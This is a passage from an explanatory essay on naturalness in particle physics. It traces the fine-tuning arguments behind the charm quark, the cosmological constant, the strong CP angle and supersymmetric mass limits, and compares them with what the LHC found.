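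Naturalness was only part of the reason the charm quark prediction succeeded. Gaillard and Lee also had a definite theory from which they could calculate the charm quark's effect, and a measurement to compare it with. Naturalness supplied the assumption that no other large contribution was cancelling that effect. Physicists who expected superpartners near 1 TeV made the same assumption with much less to go on, because they did not know which of several theories was right.

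Without a definite theory, the kaon argument could mislead. In *Understanding naturalness*, a 2019 CERN Courier interview, Craig accepts that Gaillard and Lee made a real prediction but recalls that the same arguments also led to a badly wrong value for the weak force's energy scale. A cutoff of 2 or 3 GeV can be read as the energy where the weak force changes, but the W boson, which carries that force, has a mass of 80 GeV. Craig concludes that naturalness can give a scale at which a theory should change without showing what the change is.

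### How many successes were there?

Physicists broadly agree that charm is the only one of these three cases that was predicted in advance. Giudice calls the electron and pion arguments "a posteriori deductions", and Craig calls them post-dictions. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* ranks charm as the criterion's greatest achievement. Physicists disagree about how strongly the rest of the record supports naturalness. Craig refers to a "handful" of successful predictions and many post-dictions, and thinks these make it reasonable to keep using naturalness as a strategy. Some critics count charm as the only prediction naturalness has made, and doubt that it justifies extrapolating to the Higgs boson.

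Post-dictions are still evidence, because the positron and the rho meson could have been absent below the calculated limits, and then physicists would have had real cancellations to explain. But physicists picked these examples after they knew the answers. Nobody listed small quantities in advance and recorded how many turned out to involve a cancellation, so we can't estimate a success rate from these three successes.

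Such arguments have also failed. Giudice describes an example from antiquity, when Greek astronomers put Saturn, the outermost planet they knew, at about 20,000 Earth radii and assumed that the stars were not much farther away. If the Earth moved around the Sun, stars at that distance would visibly shift during the year. Nobody saw a shift, so they rejected Aristarchus's idea that the Earth moves. Copernicus later had to put the stars at least 1.5 million Earth radii away, which left a large gap that is real but that nothing explained. This case is evidence against expecting ratios to be near one, though it involves no cancellation.

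A more recent failure concerns supersymmetry. Physicists who required a fine-tuning score below 10 expected superpartners to appear at LEP2, the final stage of the collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000, but none did. According to Giudice, by 2008 supersymmetric theories could pass experimental tests only with tuning at the level of a few percent, and essentially the same was true of every other known solution to the hierarchy problem.

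### The cosmological constant

The cosmological constant represents the energy density of empty space, ρ<sub>V</sub>. A positive value makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Particle physicists express energy density as an energy to the fourth power, and the measured value is about (2.3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> eV)<sup>4</sup>.

Quantum fluctuations up to a cutoff Λ should contribute roughly Λ<sup>4</sup>/16π² to the vacuum energy. If Λ is the Planck scale, this is about 10<sup>120</sup> times the measured value. Profumo notes that a cutoff at the energy scale of the weak force still leaves a mismatch of about 60 orders of magnitude. The hierarchy problem depends on physics at heavier mass scales, but this problem remains even if we drop the cutoff and keep only the effects of known particles. Craig finds that the top quark alone should contribute about 10<sup>53</sup> times the measured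 value.

Current theories would have to fail at about 3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> eV to avoid a cancellation in the vacuum energy. A photon of visible light has several hundred times that energy, and the theories work well for light, atoms and particle collisions far above it. Giudice considers whether supersymmetry could help, because exact supersymmetry makes the vacuum energy vanish. But it would have to be exact down to 3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> eV, and experiments had ruled that out long before the LHC.

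Profumo argues that the prediction for the cosmological constant was never as well grounded as the one for the Higgs mass. Without gravity, only differences in energy are observable, so the total energy of the vacuum has no effect. The theorems showing that heavy particles have little influence at low energy assume a fixed spacetime, but the cosmological constant matters only because it curves spacetime. To say what value would be natural, physicists would need to know how vacuum energy gravitates at all scales, including those where their theory of gravity breaks down.

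Craig agrees that physicists may misunderstand how vacuum energy gravitates, but gives reasons to take the problem seriously. Fluctuations of the electron field measurably shift the energy levels of atoms, and gravity should act on that energy as it does on any other. The vacuum energy should also have changed when the early universe cooled and quarks became bound into protons and neutrons. For a typical strong-force energy of 200 MeV, that change would be more than 10<sup>43</sup> times today's vacuum energy, so something would have had to compensate for it in advance.

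The prediction still failed, but Profumo's objection limits how much that failure implies about the Higgs boson, because undiscovered heavy particles could affect its mass even without gravity. Before the LHC started, Giudice suggested that the explanation for the cosmological constant might lie outside effective field theory, and asked how anyone could be sure that the same was not true of the Higgs mass.

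Physicists have also looked for mechanisms that would make the vacuum energy small. Craig describes one, proposed by Larry Abbott, in which a field lowers the vacuum energy in tiny steps and almost stops once the energy is as small as the observed value. This mechanism doesn't need a cancellation set up at the start. But the descent takes about 10<sup>450</sup> years, and by then expansion has diluted away all the matter in the universe.

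### Weinberg's selection argument

In *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant* (1987), Weinberg asked which values of the constant anyone could observe. Galaxies form when gravity pulls together regions slightly denser than their surroundings. Expansion thins out matter but leaves the vacuum's energy density unchanged, so a positive vacuum energy eventually dominates, and any region that has not collapsed by then never will. If the vacuum energy is too large, it dominates before galaxies can form, and there are no stars, planets or observers.

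Craig gives a simplified version of the calculation. Astronomers have seen quasars, the bright centres of young galaxies, from a time when the universe was a fifth of its present size and matter was 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 times denser. A vacuum energy smaller than the matter density at that time would not have prevented them from forming. The full calculation raises the limit by a factor of π²/3, to about 410 times today's matter density, which is still about 118 orders of magnitude below the Planck-scale estimate.

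Others had made similar suggestions, including Thomas Banks in 1985 and John Barrow and Frank Tipler in 1986. Dimopoulos heard the argument from Weinberg in 1987 and left thinking "the great man had lost his marbles", but he has since changed his mind.

Weinberg also said that a constant far below the limit would count against the explanation, because the need for galaxies could not explain why it was so small. A galaxy survey by Edwin Loh and Earl Spillar had recently suggested a value more than three orders of magnitude below the limit, and Weinberg accepted that such a result, if correct, would defeat the argument. The survey was wrong, and the real value is about two orders of magnitude below the limit, though Craig finds it "far from obvious" that a gap of two orders of magnitude is better than a gap of three.

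### Typical among observed cases

An upper limit is a weak prediction, since it permits any smaller value. In *Theories of the Cosmological Constant* (1996), Weinberg pointed out that typical observers would measure less than the limit, so their average is a better estimate of what we should find. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, a paper completed in 1997, then calculated the whole probability distribution. They imagined many "subuniverses" with different values of ρ<sub>V</sub> and used the formula

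P<sub>obs</sub>(ρ<sub>V</sub>) = A(ρ<sub>V</sub>)P(ρ<sub>V</sub>) / ∫ A(ρ<sub>V</sub>)P(ρ<sub>V</sub>) dρ<sub>V</sub>.

P is the original weighting over possible values, and A is the average number of astronomers who would measure each value. The formula multiplies the two and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A value can therefore be extremely rare among all subuniverses and still be typical among the observed ones.

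Martel and colleagues took P to be constant over the values that allow observers. That range is minute compared with the energies of particle physics, and any smooth distribution is nearly flat over a small enough range. The exception would be a distribution with a special feature at zero, and they knew of no reason to expect one. They compared this with the distribution of temperatures in Antarctic ice, which we would not expect to have a special feature at zero degrees Fahrenheit. Physicists have a weaker case for an even weighting of the Higgs mass, because that argument depends on the distribution over a wide range.

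They assumed that A is proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. In their model, a region collapses if its density in the early universe exceeds the average by at least the fraction

(1.46ρ<sub>V</sub>/ρ̄)<sup>1/3</sup>,

where ρ̄ is the average density of matter at that time. A larger ρ<sub>V</sub> raises this threshold, so less matter collapses. The size of the density variations came from measurements by the COBE satellite of radiation left over from the early universe.

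The resulting distribution is broad. The middle 90 percent of observers measure values between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average. Values thousands of times smaller than the average are very unlikely, because far more observers measure larger ones. The calculation therefore makes a constant very close to zero improbable too, which the 1987 limit did not.

The astronomical evidence available in 1997 favoured values between 0.01 and 0.15 times the average. The exact range depended on how large a clump of matter must be to produce observers, which nobody knows. By the probabilities Martel and colleagues tabulated, about 3 percent of observers would measure a value below the bottom of this range, and about a quarter would measure one below the top. Our value was therefore fairly low, but not low enough to rule out the explanation.

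### What the 1998 discovery tested

In 1998, two teams studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, apparently because of a vacuum energy density two to three times the present density of matter. Alexander Vilenkin, in *Anthropic predictions* (2004), wrote that selection arguments had predicted the nonzero value well before anyone observed it. That is a fair description of the 1987 argument, which gave a reason to expect a nonzero constant when the evidence for one was weak. It fits the 1997 calculation less well, because by then several lines of evidence already suggested a positive vacuum energy of up to three times the matter density, and Martel and colleagues compared their results with that figure.

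Dimopoulos considers the outcome a striking success for selection arguments but not a proof that other universes exist. The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- There are many regions or universes in which the cosmological constant takes different values.
- The distribution of those values is smooth near zero.
- The other constants are the same as ours, or vary independently of the cosmological constant.
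- The number of observers is proportional to the amount of matter in galaxies.
- We are typical observers.

Some cosmological theories provide such an ensemble. In Andrei Linde's chaotic inflation, our big bang produced one of infinitely many expanding regions. In 2000, Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski showed that string theory could allow so many closely spaced values of the cosmological constant that some would be as small as ours. No observation has confirmed any of this.

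The assumption about other constants matters a lot. In the 1997 model, the average observed value grows as the cube of the density variations in the early universe. Craig points out that these variations could be at least ten times larger without ruling out observers. In subuniverses where they are ten times larger, the average would be a thousand times higher, and a value like ours would be very unusual. Martel and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the other constants at our own values when they calculated the probability.

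Counting observers is also harder than the formula makes it look. If the ensemble is infinite, so is the number of astronomers, and Martel and colleagues admitted that they had not worked out what to do in that case. De Simone, Guth and colleagues agreed in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) that a flat weighting fits the observed value reasonably well, but noted that the volume of a realistic multiverse grows without limit, so the prediction depends on how physicists choose to count. By 2005 Weinberg had put the probability of the observed value at 15.6 percent. Peter Woit, in the blog post *Weinberg Goes Anthropic* (2005), doubted that anyone could put error bars on such a number.

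Astronomers could have refuted the explanation by finding a much smaller constant, but Martel and colleagues acknowledged that finding a likely value could not confirm it. Only progress in fundamental physics could establish whether the other subuniverses exist. Martel and colleagues wrote that if they do, "these anthropic arguments are just common sense". In *The cosmological constant problems*, Weinberg (2001) thought that in one class of theories anthropic selection might apply to the cosmological constant "but probably to nothing else". Dimopoulos and others later extended it to the Higgs mass.

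### The strong CP angle

Selection does little to explain why the angle θ, one of the constants that describe the strong force, is so small. CP is the symmetry between particles and the mirror images of their antiparticles. The weak force violates it, so physicists see no general reason for the strong force to respect it, and θ could in principle be any angle. A nonzero θ would separate positive from negative charge inside the neutron, giving it an electric dipole moment of about 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> × θ in units of the electron's charge times a centimetre. Experiments have shown that the moment is no larger than 1.8 × 10<sup>−26</sup> in the same units, so θ is below about 10<sup>−10</sup>.

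As far as anyone can tell, a θ of a hundredth would have made no important difference to the early universe or to the chance of observers arising. Typical observers should then measure a far larger θ than we do, unless θ is linked to some other constant that anthropic selection does restrict. This makes it more attractive here to look for a physical mechanism that keeps θ small. One possibility is that CP or mirror symmetry is exact at very high energy and breaks in a way that leaves θ small. The best-known proposal is the axion, a particle whose field adjusts until θ is zero. It requires another symmetry to hold with extraordinary accuracy, which is itself hard to explain. Experimenters have not found an axion, and physicists still don't know why θ is so small.

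### The cases compared

The table lists the two arguments about the cosmological constant separately because they gave different predictions. How much these cases should change anyone's confidence in similar arguments depends partly on how the cases were selected.

| Case | What the argument implied | Made in advance? | Outcome | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the stars | Stars not far beyond Saturn | Yes | Wrong | Concerns a ratio, not a cancellation |
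| Electron's self-energy | New physics below 70 MeV | No | Positron, 0.5 MeV | Dirac had other reasons for the positron |
| Pion masses | New physics below 850 MeV | No | Rho meson, 770 MeV | Rho already known |
| Kaon masses | Charm quark no heavier than about 1.5 GeV | Yes, in 1974 | Charm quark, 1.2 GeV | Relied on a definite theory; similar arguments gave a wrong weak scale |
| Superpartners at LEP2 | Discovery by 2000 | Yes | None found | Depends on how much tuning is acceptable |
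| Cosmological constant, no cancellation | New physics near 3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> eV | No | None at that energy | Gravity may put the case outside the argument's scope |
| Cosmological constant, selection | A nonzero value not far below the limit for galaxies | Yes, in 1987; partly by 1997 | Acceleration found in 1998; value on the low side | Needs an unobserved ensemble and a way to count observers |
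| Strong CP angle | A mechanism, such as the axion | Yes | Open | No axion found; other mechanisms possible |

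## What did naturalness predict for the LHC, and how firmly?

Naturalness alone gave only a rough prediction for the LHC, that something besides the Higgs boson should appear by about 1 TeV. Giudice reached this figure in January 2008 by requiring that the quantum correction to the Higgs mass be no larger than 182 GeV, the largest Higgs mass that measurements then allowed. To get mass limits for specific particles, physicists also had to choose a theory, decide which of its constants to treat as inputs and say how much fine-tuning they would accept. Most of the published limits concern supersymmetry and put several superpartners well within the LHC's reach, but other defensible choices would have put the same particles beyond it.

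### The Barbieri–Giudice measure

According to Borrelli and Castellani, the first testable prediction from naturalness came in 1988. That year, Barbieri and Giudice's *Upper Bounds on Supersymmetric Particle Masses* applied their fine-tuning measure, Δ, to the Z boson, an electrically neutral carrier of the weak force with a mass of 91.2 GeV. In a supersymmetric theory, the Z boson's mass m<sub>Z</sub> depends on inputs that include the masses of superpartners. Δ is about the percentage by which m<sub>Z</sub>² changes when the input it is most sensitive to changes by 1%. The Z boson's mass could be used in place of the Higgs boson's, which was still unknown, because both reflect the energy scale of the weak force.

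Baer, Barger and Savoy (2015) point out in *Upper bounds on sparticle masses from naturalness* that if m<sub>Z</sub>² is a sum of terms that are each proportional to one input, the measure Δ is the size of the largest term divided by m<sub>Z</sub>². If Δ is 100, the other terms have to cancel about 99 percent of the largest one.

### Top superpartners of 500 GeV and 1.5 TeV

The top quark's superpartners matter most, because they are what cancels the largest correction to the Higgs mass. Papucci, Ruderman and Weiler (2011), in *Natural SUSY Endures*, give the formulas for an example. In the simplest supersymmetric theory, to a good approximation,

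m<sub>Z</sub>² = −2m<sub>H</sub>² − 2M²,

where M is roughly the Higgsino's mass and m<sub>H</sub>² is the mass term of the Higgs field that interacts with the top quark. If the top quark's two superpartners both have mass m and do not mix, they change m<sub>H</sub>² by about

−(3y²/8π²) × 2m² × ln(Λ/1 TeV).

As before, y is the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs field. Λ is now the energy at which supersymmetry breaking first affects the superpartners. If y is 1 and Λ is 20 TeV, the logarithm is 3, and the superpartners add about 0.46m² to m<sub>Z</sub>².

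| Mass of both top superpartners | Contribution to m<sub>Z</sub>² | Ratio to the observed (91.2 GeV)² |
|---|---|---|
| 500 GeV | (338 GeV)² | 14 |
| 1.5 TeV | (1,013 GeV)² | 123 |

The last column gives the score for the input m². At 500 GeV, raising m² by 1 percent raises m<sub>Z</sub>² by 14 percent. At 1.5 TeV, the same change more than doubles m<sub>Z</sub>². A physicist who accepts scores up to 10 would therefore expect top superpartners below about 430 GeV. Accepting scores up to 100 raises that limit to about 1.35 TeV. Using m as the input instead of m² doubles the scores.

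The choice of Λ matters more. In many supersymmetric theories it is near 10<sup>16</sup> GeV, which makes the logarithm, and so the scores, ten times larger. But the formula is crude over such a wide range of energies. In the fuller calculation that Baer and colleagues quote, m<sub>Z</sub>² includes 0.73 times the squared mass of one top superpartner and 0.57 times that of the other. If one input sets both masses, the scores are about 39 for masses of 500 GeV and 350 for masses of 1.5 TeV. These are masses at 10<sup>16</sup> GeV, which differ from those a collider would measure.

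The same calculation includes −1.27 times the squared mass of the Higgs field at 10<sup>16</sup> GeV. If a single input sets this mass too, the three terms almost cancel, and their combined score at 1.5 TeV falls from 350 to about 8. Baer and colleagues argue that physicists should combine terms in this way, because any sensible theory of supersymmetry breaking would link the masses. In 2008, Giudice considered similar links and found their benefit hard to assess without a solid theoretical reason for them. The disagreement is about which cancellations count as coincidences, which the formula for Δ does not determine.

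### The published mass limits

The limits cover several kinds of superpartner. Squarks are the superpartners of quarks, and gluinos are the superpartners of gluons, which carry the strong force. Charginos and neutralinos are the charged and neutral superpartners of the Higgs bosons and of the carriers of the weak force and electromagnetism.

In 1988, Barbieri and Giudice required Δ to be below 10. Nobody had yet measured the top quark's mass, so they gave their limits on superpartner masses as functions of it. Charginos and neutralinos had to be lighter than 100 to 200 GeV, while squarks and gluinos could be heavier than 1 TeV. Barbieri and Giudice presented the limits as an objective way to test, or disprove, low-energy supersymmetry.

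The top quark's large mass tightened the limits. Baer and colleagues calculate that, with the measured top mass, the same requirement puts the lighter chargino below about 100 GeV and the gluino below about 350 GeV. LEP2 then excluded charginos up to 103.5 GeV, so by the original standard the simplest supersymmetric theory already looked doubtful before the LHC started.

Anderson and Castaño (1994), in *Naturalness and superpartner masses*, whose subtitle is "When to give up on weak scale supersymmetry", used a different measure. They thought that Δ exaggerated fine-tuning because a score can be high without any cancellation. Their example in *Measures of fine tuning* was the proton's mass, which is sensitive to the strength of the strong force at high energy. They therefore divided the sensitivity c by an average sensitivity c̄ over the range of values that the input could have:

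γ = c/c̄.

Anderson and Castaño computed the average with two weightings, one uniform over the values of the input and the other uniform over its orders of magnitude. The limits hardly changed. But both weightings are smooth, so this result doesn't address the concentrated weightings that Wells could not rule out.

They calculated γ for about 2,000 combinations of inputs in the simplest supersymmetric model and required it to be below 10. Their main limits were about 250 GeV for the lighter chargino, 700 GeV for squarks and 800 GeV for gluinos. The most natural masses were about 50 GeV for the chargino and 250 GeV for squarks and gluinos. They also found that no model consistent with existing searches met Barbieri and Giudice's requirement, since the lowest Δ was above 30. Dividing by the average brought some of these models below 10. The proton example is a good independent reason for the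 change, but the change came when the older standard had started to fail.

The table gives the ranges behind these figures, along with limits from 2011, when the LHC had begun its searches.

| Source of limits | Tuning accepted | Lighter chargino | Squarks | Gluino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbieri and Giudice, top mass unknown | Δ below 10 | 100–200 GeV | Can exceed 1 TeV | Can exceed 1 TeV |
| Same requirement, measured top mass | Δ below 10 | 100 GeV | – | 350 GeV |
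| Anderson and Castaño | γ below 10 | 200–300 GeV | Top: 500–600 GeV; others: 600–800 GeV | 600–800 GeV |
| Papucci and colleagues | About 1 part in 5 | 200–350 GeV | Top: 500–700 GeV; others can be much heavier | 900–1,500 GeV |

The limits for the other squarks depend heavily on whether all squarks start with the same mass at high energy. Dimopoulos and Giudice (1995), in *Naturalness Constraints in Supersymmetric Theories with Non-Universal Soft Terms*, did not assume that they do. The gluino and the top superpartners still had to be below about 400 GeV, but the superpartners of the lighter quarks could reach 900 GeV, or 5 TeV in some theories. These quarks interact so weakly with the Higgs field that their superpartners barely affect its mass. *Naturalness and the Status of Supersymmetry* puts the limit from the one-loop correction alone at 10,000 TeV for the lightest quarks' superpartners,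 though other effects lower it to 4–10 TeV. Naturalness therefore gave no general reason to expect most of the squarks at the LHC.

Some physicists avoided fine-tuning measures. In *Upper Bounds in Low-Energy SUSY*, Kane, Kolda and colleagues (1994) called the fine-tuning requirement "ambiguous" and found that other requirements usually kept superpartners below 1 or 2 TeV in a restricted version of supersymmetry.

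### When to give up

Anderson and Castaño were unusually explicit about what would count against supersymmetry. In *Challenging weak-scale supersymmetry at colliders* (1995), they expected that finding no superpartners at the LEP2 and Tevatron colliders would weaken the case for it "measurably, but not catastrophically". In their view, if the LHC found none either, supersymmetry could no longer naturally explain the weak force's energy scale.

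They also criticised the common rule that superpartners should be "at or below 1 TeV". The precision required of the inputs increases steadily with mass, so there is no threshold at 1 TeV between natural and unnatural masses. By their measure, a 1 TeV squark needs inputs adjusted 16 times more precisely than a 200 GeV squark does.

Other physicists raised the threshold as searches ruled out lighter superpartners. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* describes a gradual shift from 10 towards 20, and Baer and colleagues cite later work that accepted scores of about 100 or even 1,000. They suspect that physicists were reluctant to give up a beautiful theory. Jonathan Feng offers a more charitable interpretation in *Naturalness and the Status of Supersymmetry*. Before there were data, theorists asked which masses were most natural and often demanded a score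 below 10, which raised hopes that the LHC would find superpartners as soon as it started running. Feng instead asked colleagues to suppose that superpartners had been found, and to say how high the score could be before they stopped regarding the hierarchy problem as solved. Their answers ranged from 100 to 1,000 or more.

This is a reasonable question, but it makes the prediction much weaker. Mass limits grow with the square root of the accepted score, so accepting 1,000 instead of 10 raises them tenfold. Even at a fixed score of 100, Feng's limit for the top superpartners is about 800 GeV if Λ is at the Planck scale and about 7 TeV, far beyond the LHC's reach, if Λ is low.

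### Evidence from coupling unification

Supersymmetry also had support that didn't depend on naturalness. The strengths of the three forces change slowly with energy, at rates that depend on which particles exist. Grand unified theories require the strengths to become equal at some very high energy. In 1981, Dimopoulos, Stuart Raby and Frank Wilczek calculated how superpartners near the weak force's energy scale would affect this. The superpartners raised the energy of unification by a factor of about 30, and the predicted value of a number that relates the weak force to electromagnetism by about 10 percent. Measurements at the time favoured the older prediction, made without superpartners, though with large errors.

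Dimopoulos recalls in his memoir that optimism faded in the late 1980s because experimenters had found neither superpartners nor the proton decay that grand unified theories predicted. The field's annual workshop ended in 1989 with a meeting called "The Last Workshop on Grand Unification".

In 1991, precise measurements from LEP and a collider at Stanford let physicists extrapolate the strengths of the three forces upwards by about 14 orders of magnitude in energy. In the Standard Model, the three values missed each other by much more than the experimental error. With superpartners, they met to within a few percent near 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> GeV. Many physicists concluded that they had already seen the effects of superpartners in quantum corrections, and that the particles themselves "could not be far away".

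The result was impressive because the calculation came ten years before the measurements. But it was much better evidence that superpartners exist than that they are light. The extrapolated strengths depend only logarithmically on the superpartners' masses, and squarks can be very heavy without spoiling unification. Feng calls unification "a blunt tool" for estimating these masses. He reaches a similar conclusion about dark matter, unseen matter that neutralinos might make up. Some kinds of neutralino could be dark matter with masses as high as 1 to 3 TeV, far above what the LHC could then detect. The case for lighter superpartners still rested mainly on naturalness.

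### The LEP paradox

LEP found no superpartners, and its measurements also made the general argument for new physics near 1 TeV harder to sustain. Barbieri and Strumia (2000) report in *The 'LEP paradox'* that the measurements agreed with the Standard Model if the Higgs boson's mass was between 100 and 200 GeV. To estimate how much unknown physics the data still allowed, they added terms to the Standard Model suppressed by powers of a cutoff Λ, with coefficients of 1 or −1. For a light Higgs boson, the data set a lower limit on Λ of 2 to 10 TeV, depending on the term. Barbieri and Strumia took 5 TeV as a typical limit.

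Fluctuations of the top quark field up to 5 TeV would change the squared Higgs mass by about (1.5 TeV)², roughly 100 times its expected value. If such large contributions do not cancel, new physics should appear below about 1 TeV. This conflicted with another expectation about generic values, that new physics would affect LEP's measurements with dimensionless coefficients near one, in which case it should not appear until several TeV.

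Supersymmetry offered a solution. In its usual form, superpartners affect such measurements only through loops. *Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2006) notes that this makes their effects much smaller, so superpartners could be light without conflicting with LEP's results.

The simplest supersymmetric theory had another problem. Before quantum corrections, its lightest Higgs boson cannot be heavier than the Z boson, but LEP2 had excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson below 114.4 GeV. Papucci and colleagues calculate that corrections could raise the Higgs mass enough if the top quark's superpartners had an average mass of about 1.2 TeV, which would give a score of about 80 in the earlier example. Strong mixing between the two superpartners could reduce the required mass to about 250 GeV, and more complicated theories could avoid the problem.

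Most random choices of the theory's inputs gave superpartners that experiments had already excluded. Barbieri and Strumia argued that this mattered for the LHC, because if supersymmetry had survived only through an accidental cancellation, superpartners above 1 TeV would require an accident only slightly less likely. They preferred to look for a reason for the near-cancellation, and conjectured that suitable models might have top superpartners near 400 GeV.

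In *Ten Lectures on the ElectroWeak Interactions* (2007), Barbieri asked whether experimenters should already have seen the physics that makes the weak force's energy scale natural. Dimopoulos and Arkani-Hamed had already gone further in 2004 by proposing what became known as Split Supersymmetry, which gives up a natural Higgs mass but keeps unification and a dark matter candidate. Its squarks can be far too heavy for the LHC to produce.

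### What physicists said before the results

Despite these difficulties, some physicists made confident public predictions. A 2002 lecture, *Introducing the Little Higgs*, said the hierarchy problem was why physicists were "convinced that new physics will be discovered at the TeV scale."

Iliopoulos (2008), in a March talk titled *Following the Path of Charm*, claimed "with confidence" that the LHC would reveal new physics, though he could not say what kind. His argument, modelled on his work on the charm quark, covered two cases. If there was no light Higgs boson, there had to be new strong forces, whose effects the LHC should generally detect. If there was a light Higgs, something had to protect its mass from corrections that grow as Λ². The discovery of a 125 GeV Higgs boson ruled out the first case, leaving the second, which is the only one that depends on naturalness.

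Giudice was more guarded. He wrote that the naturalness criterion would have failed if the LHC found no new phenomena linked to the TeV scale, but acknowledged that coincidences at the level of a few percent do happen. For example, the Sun and the Moon appear the same size from Earth to within about 5 percent, for no deeper reason. In *On the eve of the LHC*, Grinbaum (2008) rejected the use of fine-tuning to compare theories. He observed that simple theories had to be fine-tuned to fit the existing data, while less tuned ones were complicated. He thought physicists were tempted to rank theories by fine-tuning because they lacked decisive experiments.

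### The bets

In July 2000, physicists at a meeting in Copenhagen passed around a document for bets on whether the LHC would find supersymmetry within ten years. The stakes were bottles of liquor, and 't Hooft recalled in Symmetry's *The supersymmetric bet* that "we were enjoying ourselves". In 2011 the participants extended the bet by five years because the collider was late. Anyone could change sides, but few did, according to the Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016).

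The 2011 version of the bet had 20 signatures for supersymmetry and 24 against. Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016) reports that each loser owed a bottle of cognac worth at least $100. Arkani-Hamed was among the losers, and David Gross, a Nobel laureate who had not signed, lost a separate bet on supersymmetry. Woit's blog post *Not Ever Wrong* notes that 't Hooft, who had proposed the symmetry criterion for naturalness, bet against supersymmetry.

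Wilczek, who had worked on the 1981 unification calculation, bet the theoretical physicist Garrett Lisi $1,000 in 2009 that the LHC would detect a superpartner by July 2015. They later extended the bet by a year because of delays, and Wilczek conceded in August 2016, according to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016). In a post on Physics Forums, Lisi argued that unification did not require superpartners, because the strengths of the forces could also meet if there were eight Higgs fields instead of one. He also suspected that the failed prediction for the vacuum energy reflected a poor understanding of quantum fields in the presence of gravity. Lisi described himself as out of step with most theorists.

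The Copenhagen signatures show that informed physicists disagreed, but they are not a survey of the field. The signers happened to attend and wanted to bet, and by 2011 the LHC was already running. Someone could also bet against supersymmetry and still expect some other natural explanation of the Higgs mass. The physicist Jacques Distler made a bet closer to the general prediction. Any physics beyond the Standard Model at the LHC could have won it for him, but he lost $750.

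## What did the LHC find?

The LHC found the Higgs boson but none of the other new particles that naturalness had led many physicists to expect. ATLAS and CMS, the collaborations that run its two general-purpose detectors, announced the Higgs discovery on 4 July 2012. The last collisions for physics took place on 14 June 2026, according to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*. By then the collider had delivered 540 inverse femtobarns of data to each detector. An inverse femtobarn corresponds to about 100 trillion proton collisions.

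The experiments also discovered more than 85 hadrons, but these are new combinations of known quarks, so they don't bear on the naturalness prediction. In *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, Wolchover reported in January 2026 that the data contained only the 25 known elementary particles, and that the LHC's measurements had matched the Standard Model better as they became more precise. New particles about as heavy as the Higgs boson should already have appeared as clear bumps in the data. Strassler told Wolchover that lighter ones could still be there, because physicists have left much of that range unexplored.

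Physicists are still analysing the data. Many of the limits below come from the collider's second run, which supplied about 140 inverse femtobarns, roughly a quarter of the total.

### A Higgs boson at 125 GeV

The Higgs boson's mass was partly good news for supersymmetry. In the simplest supersymmetric theory, the lightest Higgs boson cannot be heavier than about 130 GeV even after quantum corrections, so a heavier one would have ruled the theory out. In *Prospects for supersymmetry at high luminosity LHC*, Baer, Barger and colleagues (2025) count the measured value as indirect support.

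But 125 GeV is near the top of the allowed range, and reaching it takes large corrections from the top quark's superpartners. These corrections grow only with the logarithm of the superpartners' mass, so a slightly heavier Higgs boson requires much heavier superpartners. An average mass of 1.2 TeV would have been enough to reach the 114 GeV limit from LEP2. *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry – really?* (Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi, 2025) puts the average needed for 125 GeV at 3 TeV or more, unless the two superpartners mix strongly. In the earlier example with a Λ of 20 TeV, two unmixed top superpartners of 3 TeV would have a fine-tuning score of about 490. The Higgs mass was therefore a problem for natural supersymmetry regardless of what the searches for superpartners found.

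### How the searches exclude masses

Most searches assume that collisions produce superpartners in pairs and that each one decays, in one or more steps, to the lightest superpartner. That particle, usually a neutralino, leaves the detector unseen and carries away momentum. Physicists look for events in which the visible momenta don't balance, and compare the number of these events with the Standard Model's prediction. If a gluino of a given mass would have produced clearly more events than the detector recorded, they exclude that mass.

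ATLAS and CMS usually calculate the expected number of events using simplified models, which contain only two or three new particles and often assume that the heavier one always decays in the same way. This makes results easy to compare, but every complete supersymmetric theory is more complicated.

The lower limits on the gluino's mass reach about 2.4 TeV at ATLAS and 2.2 TeV at CMS. They assume that the gluino decays to top or bottom quarks and a neutralino much lighter than the gluino. If the two masses are close, little energy is left for visible particles and the limit weakens. The limit for the lighter top superpartner is 1.2 to 1.3 TeV if the neutralino's mass is below about 500 GeV.

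Charginos are more complicated because they can be mixtures, consisting mostly of a wino (the superpartner of the W boson) or mostly of a Higgsino. Searches exclude winos up to about 1 TeV if the Higgsinos are heavier and the lightest neutralino is below 250 GeV. Baer and colleagues consider this arrangement implausible because naturalness requires light Higgsinos. If the Higgsinos weigh about 200 GeV instead, one ATLAS search excludes winos between 550 and 1,050 GeV.

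The table compares these results with the mass limits that physicists had derived from naturalness in 1994 and 2011.

| Particle | Limits from naturalness | Masses excluded by the LHC | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluino | 600–800 GeV (Anderson and Castaño); 900–1,500 GeV (Papucci and colleagues) | Up to 2.2–2.4 TeV | Decays to top or bottom quarks; much lighter neutralino |
| Top superpartners | 500–600 GeV; 500–700 GeV | Up to 1.2–1.3 TeV | Neutralino below about 500 GeV |
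| Superpartners of the lighter quarks | 600–800 GeV; can be much heavier | Up to about 2.4 TeV | Few new particles, simple decays |
| Lighter chargino | 200–300 GeV; 200–350 GeV | Up to about 1 TeV for winos; no single limit for Higgsinos | For winos: heavier Higgsinos, neutralino below 250 GeV |
| Heavy fermion partners of the top quark | 1–3 TeV (Peskin) | None found | Expected in composite and extra-dimensional theories |

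If we take the limits at face value, the gluino and the top superpartners are heavier than both sets of predictions allowed. Only light Higgsinos and the fermion partners of the top quark could still have masses in much of the range that naturalness allows. Peskin notes that naturalness limits on the fermion partners were always weaker, and hopes that experimenters will keep looking for them.

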